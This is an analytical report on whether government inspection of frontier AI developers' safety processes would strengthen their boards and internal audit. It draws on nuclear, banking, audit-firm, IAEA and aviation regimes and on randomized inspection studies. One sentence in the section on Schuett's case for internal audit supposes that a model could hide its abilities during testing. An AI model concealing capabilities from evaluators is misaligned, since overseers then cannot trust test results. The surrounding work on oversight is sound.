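# Regulatory inspection of AI developers' safety processes and its effect on internal oversight

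## What inspection is, and how AI developers oversee themselves

Governments send inspectors into nuclear plants, banks, hospitals and accounting firms to check how those organisations manage the dangers of their work. Inspectors look at the equipment or the books, but also at who signs off a risky decision, who checks that person, and what happens when somebody reports a fault. Governments are now deciding how far to apply the same approach to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Inspectors would examine the developer's safety process, meaning the procedures it uses to identify, test, decide on and reduce the risks of its models.

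It is plausible that random or repeated inspections of that process would improve a developer's internal oversight, and that the improvement would last after the inspectors leave. Internal oversight here means the work of the developer's board, its internal auditors and the outside reviewers it hires. Nobody has shown either effect. Inspections have improved measured outcomes in several industries, but there is less evidence about their effect on boards and auditors, and no published study appears to measure their effect on an AI developer. Any answer therefore depends on evidence from other industries, and on how closely an AI developer resembles a bank or a power plant.

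### Inspection, audit, evaluation and supervision

In the strict sense, an inspection is an examination of a firm by a public authority, or someone acting for it, with legal power to see what the firm has not volunteered. Related activities differ in who carries them out, on what authority, and for whom.

| Activity | Who carries it out | What gives them access | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
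| Model evaluation | The developer's staff, an outside tester or a government institute | Employment, a contract or a voluntary agreement | Usually the developer, which largely decides what to publish |
| Internal audit | A unit inside the firm, independent of the teams it checks | The board's authority | The board |
| External review | An outside auditor or evaluator who is not a regulator | Usually a contract | The firm, and outsiders who rely on the conclusions |
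| Inspection | A public authority or its agent | Legal power | The authority, and the firm through written findings |
| Supervision | Regulatory staff who follow one firm continuously | Legal power, with wide discretion to intervene | The authority |

Whether a test counts as an inspection depends more on the tester's legal power than on whether the tester works for the government. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed. But developers take part voluntarily, so these tests are evaluations, not inspections.

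Brundage and colleagues also distinguish three terms that are often confused. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. In an audit, which may involve both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

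Supervision is the broadest of these activities and includes inspections. In his post *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes it as information-gathering combined with discretion. His main model is bank supervisors, who read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and can demand changes when they notice a worrying pattern. He concedes that such discretion can become arbitrary, and that supervisors may grow deferential to companies that pay far better than the state. In the longer article behind the post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other form of regulation could, and where that goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

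Bennett goes further in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. He argues that periodic inspections and standardised reports cannot keep up with an industry this fast and complex, and that regulators need to watch individual companies continuously, backed by the threat of punishment. If he is right, the value of an occasional inspection depends mainly on whether the changes it prompts in the firm last.

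### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each role at an AI company. For example, suppose a developer has trained a new AI model and wants to release it. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The framework requires a test of whether the model can help carry out cyberattacks.

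The team that builds the model is the first line and is responsible for the risk. A research lead or product manager arranges the test, adds safeguards and reports the result upwards, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has final responsibility. Risk managers and compliance staff are the second line. They help write the test procedure and challenge the builders, for example by asking whether the test included the software tools that customers will be able to connect to the model. Internal audit is the third line. The auditors check whether the builders followed the procedure and whether the compliance staff really challenged them. They report their findings to the board but do not decide whether to release the model.

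Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do the monitoring work of the second line, but that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He advises companies against giving them that role.

The board of directors oversees all of this. It delegates running the company to management, receives separate reports from management and internal audit, and can replace the chief executive. External auditors and public authorities are outside the company and give the board additional assurance. Schuett mentions a 2015 proposal for banks by Arndorfer and Minto to count these outsiders as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit. An inspection regime that tried to strengthen a developer's own auditors would resemble this proposal.

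The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the work in a similar way. Signatories must assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These roles correspond fairly well to the board, the builders, the risk staff and internal audit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code also requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing severe risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that the code lets developers choose who provides the assurance and how to organise it.

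Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although it is widely used. He cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence on risk concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The sample is small, and perceived risk is a weak proxy for actual risk.

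Critics have also listed ways the model fails. Risk staff may be too close to the people chasing profit, or lack the skills to challenge them. They may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility, each can assume another has dealt with the problem. Schuett treats these as faults of implementation, which is reasonable up to a point but makes the model hard to refute.

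He attributes the shortage of evidence partly to the difficulty of running randomised trials on organisations. Inspections are easier to randomise than organisational structures, because an authority can choose at random which companies to visit.

### From a visit to a lasting change

For an inspection to change internal oversight, inspectors must choose what to examine, get access to it, compare it with a standard, and find a problem. The developer must then correct the problem, change how it oversees itself, and maintain that change. In the earlier example of the release decision, the builders might have run the cyberattack test on an early version of the model, then retrained it and released it without testing again.

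The authority first has to select this developer for a visit, at random, in rotation or because of a warning sign. Its inspectors need access to the test records and to the people who made the decision. They then compare what happened with a standard, which might be a statute, a code or the developer's own framework. If that standard clearly requires a test of the version customers will use, the inspectors can write a finding, which is a statement that the developer did not meet the requirement. The developer takes corrective action by testing the released version.

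The developer could stop there and the finding would be closed, but its oversight would not have changed, and the same mistake could recur at the next release. Oversight changes only if, say, internal audit starts checking at every release that the tested and released versions match, and the board starts asking for the result. The change is lasting if that check still takes place at a stated time after the inspectors have left, without another visit. An authority that counts closed findings would record a success whether or not oversight had changed.

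Inspection can also fail at an earlier stage, when inspectors have access but no clear standard to apply. They can describe what they saw but can't say that anything was wrong. Brundage and colleagues say standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage.

Researchers who want to know whether an inspection worked also have to decide what counts as success. A developer might respond to a finding by setting up a board safety committee. Anyone can confirm from a document that the committee exists. Researchers need meeting minutes, interviews and some judgement to establish whether it reads test results, questions executives and follows problems until they are resolved. Even a diligent committee may not reduce risk, because it can receive bad information or lack the authority to delay a release.

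The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how much these outcomes can differ. Gomez and colleagues recount that the company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, yet left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Equifax would have passed a check on whether the documents existed. For frontier AI, a fall in risk is especially hard to observe because the harms that most worry regulators have few or no precedents. A study of inspected developers would probably have to settle for evidence that oversight bodies do their work.

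### Why inspect the process as well as the model

A model test shows how one version of a model behaved under one set of conditions. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat such a partial result as a verdict on the whole company, and they describe several ways this happens. Developers keep many models at once, and an internal research version may have broader permissions than the public product that outsiders test. Engineers may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the system that was tested no longer exists. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A company can also defend its public product well but store the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model) on poorly protected machines.

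In each case the test result may be correct, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it, and more tests of the same model would not expose the error. To expose it, someone has to ask who decides which versions to test and who would notice a change afterwards. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the related argument that legislation should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

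Findings about a process may also stay true for longer than findings about a model. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. They judge that conclusions about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards, and that conclusions last longest when they concern who has the authority to make decisions. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they also cite a figure that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. An inspector who came once a year would therefore find models released since the last visit, but perhaps the same release committee. The committee might have changed too, because fast-growing companies reorganise often. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

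Process inspection has its own weakness, which Equifax again illustrates. Inspectors who read policies and interview directors may approve an arrangement that no longer reflects the technical facts. To avoid this, they would need to trace at least a few decisions to the test logs and access records.

No authority can follow every decision, however, which is a good reason to strengthen the company's own checks. Brundage and colleagues note that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists to match the pace of the industry. Wills adds that supervisors who hold a company's secrets become a target for hackers. Internal auditors are present between visits, know how the company works, and can read sensitive material without taking it off the premises. If an inspection makes them better at their job, it could affect many decisions that inspectors never see.

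The authority risks trusting checks that exist mainly for its benefit. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, as a warning about excessive self-certification. They prefer private auditors whom the government accredits and oversees. So far, outside assessors have concentrated on models. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little attention to developers' risk governance or safety culture.

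### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) makes the fullest argument for building the missing check inside the company, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He starts with the board, whose non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Those executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust that report, for instance by warning them that the method behind it is flawed.

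Schuett thinks directors of AI developers need such advice more than most directors because they take part in unusually consequential decisions. OpenAI's framework allowed the board to overrule management on certain decisions, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety policy. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett cites this example but says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

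Schuett's strongest argument for internal audit concerns the tests developers run on their models. A developer may never test for some dangerous capabilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. If a model could hide its abilities during testing, tests that look only at behaviour would miss them. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and check whether the company keeps to its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the leading frameworks included promises to pause development if safeguards proved inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so staff had a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Employees who feared retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditors, who report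 to the board rather than to management.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. It causes delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work and delayed the release by more weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but an executive racing a competitor may disagree. Managers can also capture a formally independent audit team through informal influence, which reporting lines don't prevent. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

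Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. He may well be right, but his argument rests on plausibility and on experience elsewhere, because he could find no frontier developer that appeared to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information up to 2024. In his earlier article, however, he noted that Microsoft, Alphabet and the other large technology companies do seem to have internal auditors, but that they often neglect the risks AI poses to society. A developer inside such a company may have access to a mature audit department that has never examined a decision to release a model.

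Schuett does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and suggests that regulation may eventually have to require internal audit. Such a requirement would ensure that an audit team exists. Someone from outside would still have to compare the auditors' drafts with what reached the board to learn whether the team has the skills to question a safety test, or whether managers soften its reports before the directors read them.

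## How inspectors work in nuclear power, banking and other industries

American nuclear inspectors already assess whether a power plant operator's own audits find problems and whether managers fix them. Elsewhere, some inspectors follow one bank all year, some visit audit firms every one to three years, and some arrive at a few hours' notice to count nuclear material. British officials start from a document in which a company argues that its site is safe.

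### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a manual chapter in force since July, a site with one or two reactors has two resident inspectors and a site with three reactors has three. Someone qualified should be on site every working day, with no gap longer than three working days in a row. Inspectors should also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the operator can't predict, to check whether staff keep to the same standards then.

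Every plant receives the same baseline inspections, some every quarter and others as rarely as every four years. Inspectors watch staff run the plant and maintain the equipment, and use records and interviews mainly to confirm what they see. They can examine only a small part of the work, so the NRC tells them to take a "smart" sample instead of a random one, using models that estimate which equipment matters most to accident risk. The NRC reasons that if an operator's processes handle the most important items properly, those processes are effective.

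Using risk models to choose what to inspect at a nuclear plant is an efficient way to find serious faults, but inspectors don't learn how common faults are in the rest of the plant. An operator that knows the models can also guess where inspectors will look. Inspectors at an AI developer would find it harder to choose what to inspect, because nobody has a comparable model of which steps in a release decision contribute most to the risk of a catastrophe.

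When inspectors find a problem, they first decide whether it is more than minor. The operator handles minor problems through its own corrective action programme, and the NRC does not track them. The NRC gives more serious findings a colour for their safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. It also colours the performance indicators that operators report every quarter. Together the colours determine which of the five main columns of the Action Matrix a plant falls in. The NRC (2026) sets out the matrix in its manual chapter on reactor assessment.

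| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | White results | The operator analyses the causes, and inspectors review the analysis |
| 3 | One yellow result | Inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends, and senior NRC staff meet the operator, normally in public |
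| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | A third party assesses the plant's safety culture, inspectors carry out a much wider review, and the operator explains itself to the commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | The NRC orders a shutdown |

The NRC's rules on timing are strict. Suppose inspectors close a plant's yellow finding in February, and in March they tell the operator about another fault that later proves to be yellow too. The second finding counts from 1 January, so the NRC treats the two as open together and moves the plant to column 4.

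Even after closing its findings, a plant stays in column 4 until inspectors confirm that the operator has met the commitments listed in a letter from the NRC. The agency notes that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves the column, the NRC can send inspectors back for as many as 200 extra hours to check whether the improvement lasts. But because the inspectors keep returning, a good result doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted without them.

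The NRC also wants operators to find their own problems. According to its manual, an inspector who looks only for individual violations may prompt the operator to correct symptoms and leave the causes alone. Inspectors may therefore need to examine the operator's quality assurance and safety committees. Under a separate procedure from the NRC (2026), they evaluate the operator's audits and self-assessments. The agency revised how it treats white findings that the operator identifies first in May 2026, according to a change notice from the NRC (2026). Under the current matrix, these findings leave the plant in column 1, so an operator gains by finding a fault before the inspectors do.

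Operators can also get lighter inspection by inviting outside reviewers. After a peer-review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has examined a plant, the NRC makes a one-time cut of 25% in some overlapping baseline inspections and 50% in others, including the one that covers corrective action. For plants in column 4, NRC staff may rely on a third party's assessment of safety culture only after validating the assessor's method and work. That condition would be harder to meet for AI until standards for outside assessment mature.

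In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with savings from 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors will do some of the remaining work remotely and document fewer findings of very low significance, although operators must still correct every violation. The team inspection of corrective action, the part of the programme closest to internal oversight, also moves to a three-year cycle, with two fewer people and a narrower scope, according to an NRC decision memo.

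The NRC justifies the reductions by pointing to the industry's improved performance since 2000 and to the small number of findings from some long inspections. The NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025. Those ratings may mean that the plants are safe, or that the thresholds rarely detect problems. If inspections helped improve performance, cutting them could reverse some of the improvement.

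### Continuous supervision of banks

Three federal agencies examine most American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. The law requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. Examiners work at the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. These teams meet managers and directors, examine selected subjects in depth, and read internal risk reports, some of them daily.

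Examiners score banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market prices. The management score covers the work of the board and internal audit. A bad score can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from expanding. Regulators keep the scores confidential.

Examiners also write findings, called matters requiring attention. Each one describes a weakness and the correction they expect. The directors must ensure that management responds with a plan and carries it out, and examiners check the work before they close the matter. If the bank does not act, the agencies can issue a public order, impose fines or remove directors. The FDIC has called its version a "matter requiring board attention" but is now dropping that name, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

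The new name comes with a much larger change, a joint rule that the OCC and FDIC issued on 27 August 2026. It sets out when examiners may write these findings and defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many penalties. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the definition takes effect on 2 November and covers only practices that depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also either have already done damage or be likely, if it continues, to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The OCC (2026) says examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

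The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). It has issued three versions of its operating principles in eleven months. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the October 2025 version in April 2026, and the agency published another in September 2026. According to Orrick (2026), the April version encourages examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than on procedures and documents that pose no material risk to a firm's soundness.

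In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also revised its ratings for large banks, over the lone dissent of Michael Barr, its former head of supervision. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that ratings then improved. Supervisors also closed or downgraded a number of findings to match the new principles. Neither is good evidence that the banks became safer, because the Fed had changed how it assessed them.

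Anyone who wants to copy bank supervision for AI has to decide which version to copy. A bank examiner can often estimate how much money a weak lending control might cost. An AI inspector who found that a developer's internal auditors had never looked at a release decision could seldom estimate the harm, and might have no finding to write under a test like the new American one. The agencies have a fair point that examiners can fill a board's agenda with paperwork while a serious risk grows, but a regulator that cites only likely material harm can tell a board little about whether its internal oversight works.

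### Audit firms, nuclear material and hazardous sites

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Inspectors review some of the firm's finished audits without repeating them. They read the working papers, question the audit team and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They also examine the firm's system of quality control.

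The inspectors pick many audits because something about the client or the audit team suggests a risk, and they pick others at random. The firm has no say in the choice, so its staff can't assume that a routine audit won't be inspected. The public part of the inspection report describes deficient audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, so its leaders have a reason to meet that deadline.

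An inspector could examine an AI developer's past release decisions in much the same way, by reading the test records and checking whether they supported each decision. Sampling would matter less, because a large audit firm signs hundreds of audits a year, whereas a developer makes only three or four major release decisions and an inspector could review them all. Random sampling would be more useful for the many smaller decisions, such as changes to a filter or to an internal model's permissions.

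IAEA safeguards inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The country first declares what each facility holds. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits, and compare the results with the declaration. They come more often where someone could turn the material into a weapon quickly. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours if the facility holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It may also make some routine inspections without notice, using random sampling. Countries that have accepted an additional protocol must let inspectors into other buildings on a site they are already visiting, usually at two hours' notice.

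This access depends on the consent of the state. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in 2021, and inspectors lost the extra access it had given them. The agency's strongest response to a violation is to report the country to the UN Security Council. The method also relies on material that is hard to move or hide without leaving a trace. Inspectors who arrived at an AI developer on short notice might catch staff using an untested model, but staff can copy or delete a file in far less than two hours. Inspectors would need protected access logs in place of the seals and cameras.

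In Britain, sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances fall into two hazard tiers, and the operator of a site in the higher tier must write a safety report. The report identifies the major accidents that could happen and shows that the operator has taken all necessary measures to prevent them and limit their effects. The operator must review it at least every five years, and sooner if the site changes significantly. Specialists from the safety and environmental regulators assess the report and tell the operator their conclusions. They also visit the site to check that the precautions exist and work, and the regulators must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient. The rule is stricter offshore, where an oil or gas platform cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

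A safety case lets the regulator judge a technology that has no detailed rules, which is one reason it appeals to people who think about AI. But a long, polished case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs enough expertise to challenge the argument and enough access to check it against the machine.

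### The five regimes compared

| | Nuclear plants (NRC) | US banks | Audit firms (PCAOB) | Nuclear material (IAEA) | British major-hazard sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is chosen, and how | Every plant; extra inspection depends on results | Every bank; the largest get dedicated teams | Every firm that audits listed companies; audits by risk and at random | Declared facilities, according to the material they hold; some visits at random | Every site above set quantities of dangerous substances |
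| Frequency | Daily presence; baseline inspections from quarterly to four-yearly | Every 12 or 18 months; continuous at the largest | Yearly or at least three-yearly | Varies with the material | Report reviewed at least five-yearly; site visits in between |
| Notice | Team visits planned ahead; off-hours visits unpredictable | Usually scheduled | Firm told in advance | A week, 24 hours, two hours or none | Usually planned, though inspectors can enter at any reasonable time |
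| Object inspected | Equipment, work in progress and corrective action | Finances, risk controls and management | Finished audits and quality control | Material, records and buildings | The written safety argument and the precautions on site |
| Duties on the board | Duties fall on the operator; executives meet the NRC after serious findings | Directors oversee the answer to findings | Firm's leaders have 12 months to fix quality control | None; the state carries the obligation | Duties fall on the operator, which must have a written accident-prevention policy |
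| Publication | Reports and annual letters, without security details | Formal orders public; scores and most findings secret | Deficient audits public; quality-control criticisms at first secret | General conclusions public; details confidential | Basic site information; sensitive parts withheld |
| Sanction | More inspection, fines, shutdown | Orders, fines, removal of directors | Censure, fines, loss of registration | Report to the Security Council | Enforcement notices, prosecution, ban on operation |

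Bank directors have the clearest duty to answer inspectors, but outsiders can't see how well they perform it. Nuclear inspection is much more open, though some published reports are more informative than others. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, sampled reports from all four NRC regions and found that inspectors varied widely in how much they disclosed about the evidence behind their findings. An AI regulator would find it harder than most regulators to decide what to publish, because a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help someone get around it.

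### Capture and rotation

Inspectors who spend years at one firm learn how it works, but they may also come to share its point of view. Scholars call this regulatory capture. It can arise from a financial motive, such as the hope of a job at the firm, or from daily contact with people the inspector likes and respects. Inspectors with more discretion have more room for interpretations that favor the firm.

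The NRC protects its resident inspectors' objectivity mainly by limiting how long they can stay at one site. The limit was seven years until 2025. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the commissioners' decision to raise it to ten because the agency had trouble filling the posts. Residents live in the communities around the plants, and Commissioner Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. The commissioners asked staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects objectivity.

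Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven resident inspector offices fell below 90% of their planned staff in 2025. Two of the agency's measures were also red. One tracks whether resident inspectors gain varied experience, which the agency uses as a sign of objectivity, and the other tracks whether inspectors completed the baseline programme. Aird attributes both results to the government shutdown late in the year and expects them to recover.

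Rules on repeat postings have also changed. The inspector general investigated a complaint about a resident inspector at one plant who later took the same post at a neighbouring plant run by the same operator. The appointment broke no rule, but the rules were inconsistent. In 2024 the agency had allowed repeat tours without a gap, while keeping its limit on how long each tour could last. Under the 2026 manual, an inspector must normally spend at least four years in other posts before returning, and managers should document their reasons. At nuclear fuel plants, the NRC (2026) also requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

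Rotating resident inspectors does not address industry influence on their superiors. In August 2019, industry representatives met privately with senior NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can start fires. A manager ordered the halt the same day. The inspector general found that the agency later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The managers had neither announced the meeting to the public nor documented it as agency policy required.

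Firms can also gain influence over inspectors who visit only periodically. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. Some of the information came through former PCAOB employees KPMG had hired. KPMG staff reworked audit papers before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. Selecting audits at random doesn't stop firms from preparing for an inspection if the list leaks. In banking, US law requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

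These safeguards would work less well in AI. Developers pay so much that a one-year ban might only delay a move an inspector already has in mind. Rotation would also be harder, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while the NRC can move a resident inspector among dozens of sites. An inspector who moved between AI developers would know a direct competitor's secrets.

### Delegated checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

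A regulator with too few specialists can let a manufacturer's employees do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this when it certifies aircraft. At Boeing, company engineers reviewed designs and approved documents on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, engineers roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail each time it activated. Boeing did not fully update the safety documents it had given the FAA, which had delegated much of the review to Boeing. An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA was not adequately aware of how the software worked. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019,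 and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it tests one version of a model and releases another.

Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA reported perceiving undue pressure. Yet aviation authorities had delegated such work for decades while accident rates fell, and they could not have hired enough engineers to do it all themselves. In this case, the FAA delegated the review of a system before it understood how dangerous the system had become.

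Congress tightened the rules in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and barring manufacturers from interfering with their work. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken over issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019. It returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025, when the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

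The NRC plans to delegate security drills to plant operators. Its staff have led these mock attacks, which test whether guards can defend a plant. In April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will then observe the operators' drills. Observers can still report a poor defence, but they will probably have less control over how hard the attack is. A regulator that watched an AI developer run its own cyberattack tests would have the same difficulty, and would need the skill to recognise an easy test.

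## What random and repeated inspections change, and for how long

Banks, nuclear operators and large audit firms know roughly when their inspectors will return. The effects of this predictability, and of inspections themselves, are easier to study among factories and taxpayers, because there are thousands of them and authorities have sometimes chosen at random whom to inspect. Researchers who used these random selections measured injuries, pollution, tax payments and deaths. None measured how boards or internal audit teams behaved, so their results apply to the oversight of AI developers only by analogy.

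The phrase "random inspection" can also be misleading, because random selection and surprise are separate. An authority can choose a firm at random and still warn it a month ahead, or visit every firm once a year without announcing the date.

### Why random selection matters

In the standard economic model of regulation, a firm compares the cost of following a rule with the penalty it can expect for breaking it. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) traces the model to Becker's work in 1968. The expected penalty is the chance of an inspection, multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices the violation, multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose the fine is $200,000, inspectors visit one firm in 100 each year, and they notice half of the violations at the firms they visit. The expected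 fine is $1,000 a year, and a firm that thinks only about money will ignore any rule that costs more than that to follow.

If inspectors visit only after an accident or a complaint, a firm with neither can expect no visit. Under random selection, any firm might be inspected. HMRC, the British tax authority, audits some people at random partly for this reason, according to *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019). Over the decade studied, about 4 in every 10,000 people who filed their own returns were audited at random each year, and about 280 in every 10,000 were audited because HMRC saw a risk. Someone whose false return looked ordinary would be audited only if selected at random.

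There are so few frontier developers that an authority could visit all of them every year, and choosing companies at random would then add little deterrence. Developers' uncertainty would have to come from when the inspectors visit and which decisions they examine.

*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of possible audits on everyone, from specific deterrence, the effect of an actual audit on the person audited. Most of the evidence concerns specific deterrence. A visit may change a firm's behavior by convincing managers that inspectors come more often, or find more, than they had thought. The basic model predicts no such effect because it assumes that firms already know the odds of being caught and the penalties.

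An inspection can also make people more careless. In some laboratory experiments, people report less income straight after an audit, apparently because they think another is unlikely so soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who hid in craters believing that a bomb would not strike the same place again. That belief is mistaken when inspections are truly random, but under a fixed three-year cycle a firm that has just been inspected can correctly expect almost three years without another visit.

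Random selection also lets researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes two biases that arise without random selection. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces tend to have continuing safety problems, so comparing them with other workplaces would make inspections look harmful. Injury rates also tend to fall back after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection would make inspections look helpful. If a lottery decides who gets a visit, inspected and uninspected workplaces should be alike on average in everything except the visit.

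### Workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Science*, compared 409 of them with 409 other workplaces. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as the inspected one, was its firm's only site, had at least 10 employees, and had not been inspected in the previous two years. Where several qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size.

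Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and about 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings. Among inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Levine told the subcommittee there was also evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

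A study that uses employers' injury logs to measure the effect of inspections can give misleading results. American employers must keep these logs, and inspectors often find them incomplete. A firm that then starts recording properly will appear to have become more dangerous. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Levine and his co-authors avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, which inspections give employers no new reason to record differently. An AI developer's incident log would have the same flaw, because a good inspection might well lead staff to write down more incidents.

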